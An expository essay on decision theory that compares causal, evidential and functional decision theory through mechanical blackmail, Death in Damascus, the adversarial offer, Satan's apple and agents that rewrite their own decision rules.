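### Blackmailers who ignore the victim's policy

So far, the blackmailer's decision has depended on what the victim would do. If she threatens everybody, refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent pays, like everyone else. Now suppose only one blackmailer in 500 threatens everybody, the other 499 threaten only victims they correctly predict will pay, and the victim can't tell them apart. Refusing then costs an average of $2,000 per blackmailer, compared with $1,000 for paying, so the FDT agent pays them all.

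The blackmailer might threaten everybody because she is careless or because she has deliberately bound herself to do so. Parfit, who discusses people who bind themselves in this way, distinguishes threats from warnings. If I say that I will do X unless you do Y, this is a warning if X would be bad only for you, and a threat if X would be bad for both of us. The blackmailer is making a threat, because publication would hurt her too. A purely self-interested person would have no reason to carry it out, and her victim would know this. The program solves this problem by taking the decision away from her.

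Parfit's "threat-fulfillers" make their threats credible by changing themselves so that they always carry them out, whatever the cost. He argues that if nobody can hide their dispositions, the best response is to become a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in. A threat-fulfiller has nothing to gain by threatening a threat-ignorer.

He illustrates this by imagining you and me on a desert island. You have become a threat-fulfiller, and you make me work as your slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. Killing you wouldn't help, because the bomb will go off unless you regularly dial a secret number. I manage to turn myself into a threat-ignorer, you can see that I have, and my slavery ends. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and we both die.

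Parfit thinks it was rational for me to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse you the coconut. This is much the same as Schwarz's objection, with your lapse of memory in place of the blackmailer's mistaken prediction. In a later essay, Parfit reports that Gauthier first defended the refusal, then revised his view to avoid it. An FDT agent would refuse if lapses like yours were rare enough that escaping slavery was worth the risk.

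My escape worked only because you had, as Parfit remarks, "foolishly" failed to threaten that you would ignore any change in my dispositions. If you had first bound yourself to ignore such changes, becoming a threat-ignorer would have killed me. Similarly, the father's drug in Schelling's case of the armed robber works only because the robber can still decide to leave. It would not help against a robber who had already set a bomb to go off unless the safe was opened.

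The table shows the choices facing a victim and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly. The first figure in each cell is the victim's payoff and the second is the blackmailer's.

| | Victim always pays | Victim always refuses | Victim pays only if she threatens everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| She threatens only those she expects to pay | −$1,000 / $1,000 | $0 / $0 | $0 / $0 |
| She threatens everybody | −$1,000 / $1,000 | −$1,000,000 / −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 / $1,000 |

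Threatening everybody helps the blackmailer only against the victim in the last column, who adapts to her, and not against one who always pays or always refuses. Likewise, always refusing helps the victim only if the blackmailer adapts to him. If she threatens everybody and he always refuses, each loses $1,000,000.

The victim in the last column does as well as he can against whichever kind of blackmailer he meets, but a blackmailer who knows this about him will choose to threaten everybody, and the victim will pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a powerful predictor loses in the same way. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows updateless decision theory,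 a close relative of FDT, and can simulate the human perfectly. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes FDT as a kind of "costless commitment". An FDT agent that faces an accurate predictor can treat its own decision process as if it were a public promise, and this works better the more the opponent can predict. A blackmailer can therefore weaken the commitment by not trying to predict her victim, but she gains by this only if enough victims then pay.

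In games where players can bind themselves publicly, the order in which they commit can determine the outcome. In one of the three-player examples in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), the first player threatens the second to force a commitment from him. If the third player commits first, she can bind herself to respond to the threat in a way that stops it from working on the second player. If the threatener commits first, his best commitment does not depend on the third player's commitment.

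An FDT agent's refusal has no obvious place in such an order, because the agent never announces it at a particular time. If the blackmailer bound herself to threaten everybody only because she expected people like the victim to give in, then her decision to bind herself depended on his policy, and a victim who follows FDT and understands this should refuse her too. If she would have bound herself whatever his policy, he should pay. The letter looks the same in both cases, so the victim has to judge why she bound herself to send it.

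## Death in Damascus and the adversarial offer: causal agents who take losing bets

The mechanical blackmailer gets money from followers of both CDT and EDT. In Death in Damascus and the adversarial offer, only followers of CDT lose, and an ideal reasoner that follows CDT can predict the loss.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in their 1978 paper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that Somerset Maugham told a version of the story in 1933 and that other versions date back to at least the ninth century.

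To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose the man knows how Death works. Death predicts where people will be and writes the cities in an appointment book weeks ahead. The man dies if he is in the city listed for him in the book, and survives otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death never makes a mistake, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000 because most people would rather spend their last night at home than travelling.

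The payoffs need a zero point. Let staying in Damascus and dying be worth $0.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Death is always in the same city as the agent, so the only possible results are $0 for staying and −$1,000 for fleeing. EDT and FDT agents therefore stay and save the $1,000.

### Why a follower of CDT can't settle

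Unlike in Newcomb's problem, neither act here dominates the other, so the choice depends on where the agent thinks Death will be.

Suppose the agent expects to stay in Damascus. It then believes that Death will be there. The agent's location doesn't causally affect the appointment book, so it calculates that fleeing would bring $999,000 and staying $0, and it decides to flee. But once it knows it has decided to flee, it believes that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying now looks worth $1,000,000 and fleeing −$1,000, so it decides to stay, and the cycle repeats.

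Yudkowsky and Soares list four things the agent can do. It can keep believing that it will stay in Damascus even as it rides to Aleppo. It can keep revising its beliefs until Death arrives. It can stop revising after some number of rounds and go wherever its latest beliefs favour. Or it can become uncertain about what it will do, to exactly the degree that leaves it no reason to change its mind again. Only the last suits an ideal reasoner, since the others leave it with either a false belief about its own choice or no choice at all.

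### The equilibrium

The model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms applied to Newcomb's problem shows how the agent could get there. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that it will stay. It then values staying at $100,000 and fleeing at $899,000, so it becomes less sure that it will stay. This makes it think Death is less likely to be in Damascus, and the two values move closer together. According to Armendt, an agent that adjusts its beliefs continuously will settle where the values are equal. An agent that adjusts them in jumps may swing back and forth, but it will also settle if the jumps get smaller.

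Write *p* for the probability that the agent stays. Death is always right, so *p* is also the probability that Death is in Damascus.

Stay: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

Flee: *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, so *p* = 50.05%. The agent expects to stay with probability 50.05% and flee with probability 49.95%, and it values either act at $499,500. Damascus must be slightly more dangerous to offset the $1,000 saved by staying. In Gibbard and Harper's original, fleeing costs nothing, so the equilibrium is 50% each.

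Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think that a follower of CDT should choose from this equilibrium, but for different reasons. In *No Regrets* (2007), Arntzenius starts from the maxim, which he names after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He proposes that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium and then performs a "mixed" act, doing each thing with the probability it assigns to doing it. Joyce argues that an agent should consider any free and relevant information before it chooses, including its own leanings, so it should keep deliberating until it has nothing more to learn from them. By then the acts are tied, and it can pick either.

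Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. He holds that, at each moment, it endorses whichever act is best by the agent's current beliefs, even if the agent has to stop deliberating early because it takes too much time or effort. His advice for problems like this one is to "just pick", since the options would end up tied anyway.

CDT can answer some objections by taking account of an agent's changing beliefs. In Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, and CDT recommends shooting. Egan calls this irrational, because anyone who shoots should expect to miss. Armendt replies that once Mary leans towards shooting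 and comes to expect a miss, CDT recommends not shooting. This answers the objection that CDT relies on beliefs she has given up. But she eventually reaches a tie between shooting and not shooting, and if she breaks it by shooting, she will probably miss, as most shooters do.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace, in their defence of CDT, miscalculate expected utility in many cases involving mixed acts, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

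### What the equilibrium costs

Being in equilibrium doesn't help the agent escape. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the agent breaks the tie with a pseudorandom method whose result Death can predict but the agent can't. It flees 49.95% of the time and dies every time, so its average payoff is −$499.50, compared with $0 for an agent that always stays.

MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, complained in its announcement *New paper* (2017) that a follower of CDT will "happily give up arbitrary amounts of utility in a pointless flight from Death". This overstates the loss for an agent that reaches equilibrium, because such an agent flees less often as the cost of fleeing rises. If fleeing costs $500,000, it flees 25% of the time and loses $125,000 on average, the highest average loss at any price. If fleeing costs $1,000,000, it never flees. The complaint fits better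 if the agent acts before it reaches equilibrium, because while it is sure that it will stay, it would pay almost $1,000,000 to flee.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* adds an option to the story. The agent can pay a merchant a small fee to toss a coin, and let the result decide where to go. The coin is truly random, so even Death can't predict how it will land. Wherever Death is waiting, an agent that follows the coin has a 50% chance of avoiding Death.

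Suppose the merchant charges $1, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. The agent ends up in Aleppo half the time, so the coin is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

An agent that follows EDT or FDT buys the coin, because it expects $499,499 after paying $1 for it and $0 if it stays. It would pay up to $499,500. A CDT agent in equilibrium also values buying the coin at $499,499, but it values going to either city without the coin at $499,500, so it doesn't buy it.

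| Option | Value to a follower of CDT in equilibrium | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $499,500 | $0 |
| Flee | $499,500 | −$1,000 |
| Pay $1 and follow the coin | $499,499 | $499,499 |

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to set the zero point at fleeing and dying, which would make the first two figures in the middle column $500,500. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to every option and changes nothing else.

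The agent correctly believes that it will certainly die if it doesn't use the coin. But when it calculates the value of staying, it varies its own location while holding Death's fixed, so it counts the 49.95% chance that Death is in Aleppo as a chance of survival. It therefore values its ordinary options as if they already gave it roughly the chance of survival that the merchant is selling.

The result holds whether or not the agent is in equilibrium. Lu sets out Ahmed's proof in *On Dicing with Death*. The causal expected value of following the coin is the average of the values of staying and fleeing, minus the fee. That average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so whatever the agent believes about where Death is, at least one city looks better than the coin by at least the fee.

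### How much Death can foresee

In *Dicing with death*, a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, Schwarz replies that the result depends on whether Death can predict how the agent breaks a tie. An undecided agent has to break the tie by some means other than further reasoning, and to the agent, that mechanism works like a coin toss. Ignoring the cost of fleeing, there are four possibilities.

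| What Death can foresee | Undecided follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | Survives half the time | Survives half the time and pays the fee |
| Only the coin | Survives half the time | Dies |
| Only the tie-break | Dies | Survives half the time and pays the fee |
| Both | Dies | Dies |

CDT does better in the first two rows, so Schwarz counts them against EDT. Both rows assume that a follower of EDT can't choose to remain undecided. If it could, it would, for the same reason that it would buy the coin. Ahmed needs the third row, which seems the natural one for an ideal reasoner whose whole procedure, including how it breaks ties, is visible to the predictor.

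Schwarz argues that even there CDT doesn't really recommend remaining undecided. An undecided agent whose tie-break Death can foresee is certain to die, and by CDT's calculation at least one city offers better odds. If the agent leans towards one city, the other looks better. If it is sure it will buy the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better because it saves the fee. So the agent has no equilibrium, and perhaps decision theory should then recommend nothing.

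It is unsatisfying for decision theory to give no answer when the agent still has to be somewhere tomorrow, and Schwarz has reservations about this himself. In another post, he says he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should cover as many cases as possible. He imagines a Death who is right only 60% of the time and whose sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. Going straight to either city gives a 40% chance of survival, so picking one seems better than staying undecided, even though neither choice is stable.

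He also suggests a possible extra rule for cases without an equilibrium, which ranks each state of mind by how well the agent could expect to do in it. Deciding to buy the coin ranks highest, so the rule would solve the agent's problem. But it is very close to EDT, since it values a decision by the beliefs the agent would have after making it. A follower of CDT could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is stable there and the extra rule doesn't apply.

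Lu instead asks for an explanation of how Death's powers work and why he can foresee everything except the merchant's coin. Lu considers several explanations and argues that they weaken the intuition in favour of buying. This is a fair challenge to the story, but it has a simple answer. A predictor with a copy of a deterministic agent's program can run the copy to foresee how the agent will break each tie, but can't foresee a random event outside the program.

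### The adversarial offer

Everyone who meets Death without the coin dies, so a follower of CDT can say that it had no good options. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which the agent could decline and keep its money, but pays for a losing bet instead.

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him *not* to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if she expected him to buy nothing. She is right 75% of the time, and they both know this. The buyer is risk-neutral, which means he cares only about his average winnings, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't predict.

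Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she saw it coming and left it empty. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

If he buys nothing, he loses nothing. A follower of EDT or FDT declines.

A follower of CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₁ be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy B1, *p*₂ that she predicted B2, and *p*₀ that she predicted neither. These add up to 1. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so the probability that it is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For B2 it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Together,

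(*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀

This is at least 1, so one of the boxes must be at least 50% likely to contain $3. By his reckoning, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for an expected profit of at least $0.50.

Once he has paid, he updates on his choice and concludes that the box he bought is 75% likely to be empty. Its expected value is then $0.75, so he wishes he had bought the other box or kept his dollar. He could foresee this regret before he paid.

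The seller doesn't have to predict the buyer especially well. If she is right with probability ½ + *e* when he buys, she profits by offering any prize between $2 and $2 / (1 − 2*e*). That range is $2 to $4 at 75% accuracy and $2 to about $2.04 at 51%. At 51% accuracy with a prize of $2.02, the buyer values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box he buys is worth about $0.99 on average, so she makes about a cent per sale. A follower of CDT can avoid this kind of loss only by being completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people aren't, and cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

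Newcomb's predictor gives money away, and no one has an obvious reason to do that. The seller in the adversarial offer makes money, so anyone who can predict a CDT agent has an incentive to set up the game.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The loss of $0.25 is only an average, and defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about which averages to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case into a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that guarantees the buyer a loss.

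The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she won't make the offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

He could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But a follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, even if he doesn't yet know which. He isn't making Tuesday's choice yet, so he treats it like any other uncertain event and, like an outside observer, expects an average loss of $0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid that larger expected loss.

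Tuesday's purchase is the mistake, if there is one. Someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay $0.20 if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

### Replies that make the buyer unpredictable

None of the buyer's three options is stable. If he is sure he will buy B1, B2 looks better, and if he is sure he will buy B2, B1 looks better. If he is sure he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so he wants to buy one. His deliberation settles only when he is evenly undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how he will break the tie, the box he buys is full at least half the time, and his average profit is at least $0.50. In that case, deliberating to equilibrium does better than declining, and he has no reason to pay on Monday.

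Schwarz defends CDT in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks a rational choice must have the highest expected utility at the moment it is made, so the buyer can't rationally choose either box. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, Schwarz again finds no equilibrium. He suggests that either declining is intuitively better than buying or the norms of rationality don't settle the choice. If they don't, he thinks it may be reasonable for someone who expects to buy on Tuesday to pay the $0.20.

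Schwarz's version avoids the loss against a fully informed seller only if the buyer follows the intuition that declining is better. CDT alone doesn't supply that intuition, because a buyer who is confident that he will decline believes he is turning down a good deal. Armendt's advice to just pick doesn't help the buyer, since the seller profits from whichever box he picks.

A coin that the seller can't predict doesn't reliably protect the buyer, because a follower of CDT never strictly prefers to toss it, as Ahmed's proof showed. He is willing to toss it when two boxes look equally good, but CDT equally allows him to take the first in alphabetical order, which the seller can predict. An extra cent in B1 may be enough to break the tie.

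The seller can also punish tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer pull out a coin. Tossing would then cause the boxes to be empty, so the buyer expects to lose about $1 if he buys at random. He picks a box without the coin instead and loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that noticing someone toss a coin is no less realistic than predicting his choice.

Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* explores whether causal theorists can appeal to risk aversion. A buyer who dislikes risk might well decline an even gamble between winning $2 and losing $1. But the case assumes a risk-neutral buyer, and a seller who predicts with 75% accuracy could tempt a cautious buyer by raising the prize to almost $4 and still profit on average.

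### Buyers with no belief about their own choice

Someone might instead object, with Isaac Levi, that a buyer who is still deliberating has no degrees of belief about what he will do.

This would remove the instability in Death in Damascus, because the agent could no longer infer Death's location from its own leanings. It still wouldn't make the agent buy the merchant's coin, because the proof about the coin uses only the agent's beliefs about where Death is and holds whatever they are. The argument about the boxes uses the buyer's beliefs about what the seller predicted yesterday, which is someone else's past act. If the buyer has any single set of probabilities for that, at least one box looks worth $1.50. On Monday he needs a belief about what he will do on Tuesday, but he isn't yet deliberating about that, so Levi's point doesn't clearly forbid it.

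The objection stops the loss only if the buyer also stops assigning a single set of probabilities to the seller's prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT in which he does this. He keeps several probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad buy, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more on every distribution.

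The same cautious rule works against Death. At worst, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, while following the coin is worth $499,499 wherever Death is waiting, so the agent buys the coin.

This seems the most promising repair that keeps two-boxing, but it is hard to reconcile with ideal reasoning in the adversarial offer. A buyer who knows he follows the cautious rule can foresee that he will decline. Since the seller is right 75% of the time, the buyer should think it at least 75% likely that both boxes are full, which gives each an expected value of at least $2.25. To keep declining, he has to take seriously probability distributions that his knowledge of himself seems to rule out.

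### Choosing the whole plan on Monday

On Tuesday, the buyer could also follow the plan CDT would have had him commit to on Monday. Refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20, whatever the seller predicted, so he turns down Monday's deal. But her prediction is already fixed on Monday, and at least one box still looks worth $1.50, so he plans to buy it. This loses him $0.25 on average, which is more than the certain loss of $0.20 he avoided.

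He would plan to decline only if he chose his plan before Sunday, while it could still influence her prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer show why this dependence on timing is awkward for a causal theorist. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. If it follows the plan it would have made on Thursday, it takes one box. Had there been no peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes. They also ask what happens if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. She shares his bank account, beliefs and decision rule, but it isn't clear whether his plan should include her choice.

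### Accepting the verdict

A defender of CDT can accept its recommendations in these cases and deny that they show a fault. Gibbard and Harper thought that in Death in Damascus, whatever the man chooses will turn out to have been wrong, and Lu concludes that it may be legitimate to accept CDT's unappealing verdict about the coin. This reply doesn't prevent any of the losses. It is easier to accept for Death in Damascus, where a traveller without the coin has no way to win, than for the adversarial offer, where the buyer is free to ignore the seller's boxes.

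A defender of CDT might say that it isn't meant for such situations, so judging it by them is unfair. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the adversarial offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists have long regarded as the case that shows CDT's merits. They add that predictable agents would still need some theory for deciding what to do.

The Monday payment has a more specific defence. Followers of CDT already change their minds over time in Newcomb's problem, where they favour one-boxing before the forecast and two-boxing after it. Few decision theorists count this heavily against CDT, because the agent can influence the forecast only at the earlier time. Followers of EDT have no grounds to object, since they change their minds in a similar way once they see into transparent boxes.

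No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. A defender who accepts both verdicts has to say that the buyer is right to pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid buying a box, and also right to buy one on Tuesday if he hasn't paid.

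## Whether more intelligence would repair the rule

An ideal reasoner already calculates perfectly, so more computing power wouldn't raise its payoff in any of these problems. But an agent that foresees a loss may be able to prevent it by binding itself to a better choice, avoiding information that would lead it to a worse one, or rewriting its decision rule. Soares and Fallenstein consider the suggestion that programmers can therefore leave decision theory to the machine, since an intelligent system would find and correct the faults in its own decisions. They agree that it would correct many of them but doubt that it would correct them all, because it has to use its present rule to decide which changes are improvements.

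### Binding in advance

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that "binding oneself" can mean two things. An agent may have an extra option now that settles what it will do later, such as signing a contract it can't break. Or it may have a strong will, so that it always does what it planned.

A strong will doesn't help an agent that follows CDT. A plan that agrees with CDT at every step leads to the outcome the agent would have reached anyway, and the agent can't carry out a plan that departs from CDT at a later step while still following CDT. However determined the hitchhiker is, he keeps his $1,000 once he is in town, for the same reason that the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle can't intend to drink the toxin. He needs something that takes the choice in town away from him.

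Binding can help even when nobody is predicting anything. In a 2004 paper that Meacham discusses, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Eve values each piece at its size, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any particular piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so under both CDT and EDT she should accept it. She accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

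Meacham also describes Reed Richter's variation on Death in Damascus. The man is in the desert, tired and thirsty, an hour's walk from both Aleppo and Damascus. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, taking a few steps towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back towards Damascus, where he then becomes more confident that Death is waiting instead. He walks back and forth for four hours before he has to head for the nearest city. Death will probably find him in either one, but if he could bind himself to a choice at the start, he could at least spend his last afternoon in a tavern instead of the desert.

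### Avoiding information

A follower of EDT may also do better by not learning something, as with the blindfold in transparent Newcomb. Arntzenius gives an example with lower stakes. Mary, who follows EDT, is going to bet on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Left to herself, she bets on the Yankees and makes an average of

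0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Suppose that before each bet a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If he says she will win, she bets on the Red Sox because she would rather win $2 than $1. If he says she will lose, she still bets on the Red Sox because she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $0.70 per game. According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT ignores the prediction and keeps betting on the Yankees.

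Mary can foresee this, so she would pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs. As Meacham notes, she would also bind herself to bet on the Yankees if she could do so before the predictor spoke.

Arntzenius thinks this kind of foreseeable reversal is a fault in EDT. If you know that your better-informed future self will prefer one act to another, and she has the same goals as you, you should presumably trust her judgment and prefer that act now. Mary can't trust her future self, because she knows that the Red Sox are the worse bet and that they will look like the better one whatever the predictor tells her.

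### A rewrite at noon

Binding deals with one choice at a time. An agent that could edit its own program might deal with all its choices at once by adopting a better rule. A worked example shows how far a follower of CDT would go in changing its rule.

Suppose the agent can rewrite its decision rule at noon. That evening it will face two separate Newcomb problems, each with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. One predictor scanned the agent at 11:00 and has already filled her opaque box or left it empty. The other will scan the agent at 13:00. Each predicts the agent's final choice correctly 99% of the time, so the early predictor must have foreseen the rewrite from her 11:00 scan.

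At noon the agent works out what each possible new rule would cause. The new rule will influence the 13:00 scan, so one-boxing for the late predictor is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. The new rule can't influence the 11:00 scan, so two-boxing for the early predictor is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, as in the ordinary problem. An ideal reasoner can tell that it will end up two-boxing for the early predictor, which leaves a 1% chance that her box is full. One-boxing for her is therefore worth $10,000, and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

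| What the new rule says | Value calculated at noon under CDT | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box for both predictors | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 |
| One-box for the late predictor only | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box for the early predictor only | $21,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box for both predictors | $22,000 | $22,000 |

The agent picks the rule in the second row. It gains $979,000 by rewriting itself but misses another $979,000 by not one-boxing for the early predictor too.

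Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after this kind of successor. It says the moment when the old agent produced the new code has "magical significance" to the new agent. The successor one-boxes only for a predictor who examined it after that moment. The boxes, the money and the predictors' skill don't explain why noon should matter. If the agent had rewritten itself at 10:30 instead, it would have one-boxed for both predictors.

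A CDT agent can't fully solve the problem by rewriting itself as early as possible. Meacham considers a predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent that could bind itself from its first moment would still take both boxes, because she would already have made her forecast. The same would be true of an artificial agent if the predictor based her forecast on its design before anyone switched it on.

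The agent calculates that the exception for the early predictor is worth only $1,000. If programming the exception cost $2,000, the agent would adopt plain one-boxing instead and average $979,000 more. The agent therefore does worse because it can tailor its new rule so finely.

Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent faces an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a follower of CDT can rewrite itself before the copying, it turns itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change, and it gets 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it regards the copy's behavior as fixed, sees no benefit in becoming a cooperator, and gets 1. The agent's goals are the same in both cases. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that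 what a follower of CDT aims for depends on when it considers the question as well as on its goals, because at each moment it counts only what it can still cause.

### A change the agent would pay to avoid

A follower of CDT may even resist an improvement. Soares and Fallenstein show this with "Retro Blackmail", a variation on mechanical blackmail. A researcher again demands $100 million from the trader, backed by a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, but she now has a copy of the trader's *original* source code. After she gets the copy, but before she decides about the virus, the trader has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. She knows about this chance and takes it into account.

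The trader would do best to rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher could predict this from the original code, and she wouldn't release the virus. But a follower of CDT treats her forecast as independent of what it does now. If she expects a refusal, she won't release the virus, and the rewrite makes no difference. If she expects payment, she will release it regardless, and the rewrite will make the trader lose $150 million instead of $100 million. By this reasoning the rewrite can only hurt, so the trader doesn't make it and ends up paying the researcher. If it is certain that she expects payment, it would spend $49 million to stop someone else from rewriting it.

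An agent that would pay to commit itself to refusing ordinary mechanical blackmail pays to avoid the same commitment here, because the researcher got its code before it could commit.

Choosing a policy before taking observations into account was enough in ordinary mechanical blackmail, but it isn't enough in Retro Blackmail. A version of CDT that does this still pays, because its policy can't causally affect a forecast based on code the researcher already has. To refuse, the agent has to take account of the logical dependence between its policy and the forecast, as FDT does. A CDT agent has no reason to adopt a rule that does this for predictions already under way.

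### What a follower of EDT would write

Soares and Fallenstein say briefly that EDT is unstable in a similar way. A follower of CDT ignores gains that depend on a forecast already made, while a follower of EDT ignores gains that depend on something it has already learned.

Suppose that the boxes in the noon example are transparent and that the agent follows EDT and hasn't looked into either box yet. Adopting a rule of leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box would be excellent news about both forecasts, including the one made at 11:00, so it adopts the rule for both predictors. This assumes that the rewrite is still evidence about the forecast, given everything the agent knows about itself. If it had looked into the early predictor's box at 11:30 and seen the million, its rule would no longer be evidence about that box, and it would make an exception and take both boxes. For the homeowner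 in XOR blackmail, the cut-off is the moment she reads the letter.

Meacham takes this to the extreme with an agent that believes from the start of its existence that its boxes hold particular sums. It can't bind itself before it learns what is in them, so it takes both. He doesn't count this against EDT, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich.

A rule is "self-recommending", in Brian Skyrms's phrase, if an agent that uses it to choose among rules would choose that same rule. Neither CDT nor EDT is always self-recommending. Followers of both rules would therefore rewrite themselves, but they might not end up with a good rule. More intelligence would let an agent foresee more problems and consider more alternatives, but the agent would adopt an alternative only for gains that its old rule counts. Stephen Casper has proposed more generally that even a superhumanly capable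 system could have stable weaknesses in how it makes decisions.

This limit applies to an agent that uses its rule to evaluate everything, including whether to give up the rule. People don't seem to work like this. A philosopher who has always taken both boxes might read a good argument for taking one and change her mind, without first calculating what changing it would cause. An agent that can do the same might reason its way to a better rule, though it wouldn't strictly be following CDT. It would also need arguments that settle the matter, and decision theorists still disagree after decades of debate.

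### Whether wanting to be bound counts against the rule

Defenders of CDT can accept the noon example and say that the successor is behaving correctly. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered her information, you can influence what she puts in the box, so you should commit to one-boxing. After that you can't, so two-boxing is the rational choice. At noon, the agent is in the later stage with one predictor and the earlier stage with the other. A rule of one-boxing only for the late predictor matches Burgess's advice exactly.

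In a later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) finds that Newcomb's problem has the same gap between reasons to intend and reasons to act as the toxin puzzle. An agent can therefore wish it were committed to one-boxing and still be right to take both boxes if it isn't.

Joyce defends a related view in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, where he rejects Arntzenius's maxim about foreseeable regret. He holds that rationality requires only that a person choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, using beliefs that accurately reflect her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. He thinks she is not at fault if she is sure to regret whatever she does. Joyce discusses cases like Egan's Murder Lesion, not binding, but his reasoning extends naturally to a two-boxer who wishes she had bound herself last week.

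Wanting to bind yourself doesn't always mean that your later choice will follow a bad rule. You might expect to forget something important, to come to care only about money, or to start drinking if you go to the bar. Meacham excludes such cases by requiring a rule to recommend itself only when the agent expects to update its beliefs properly, keep the same values and go on following the rule. Even then, CDT fails the requirement in Satan's apple and EDT fails it in transparent Newcomb.

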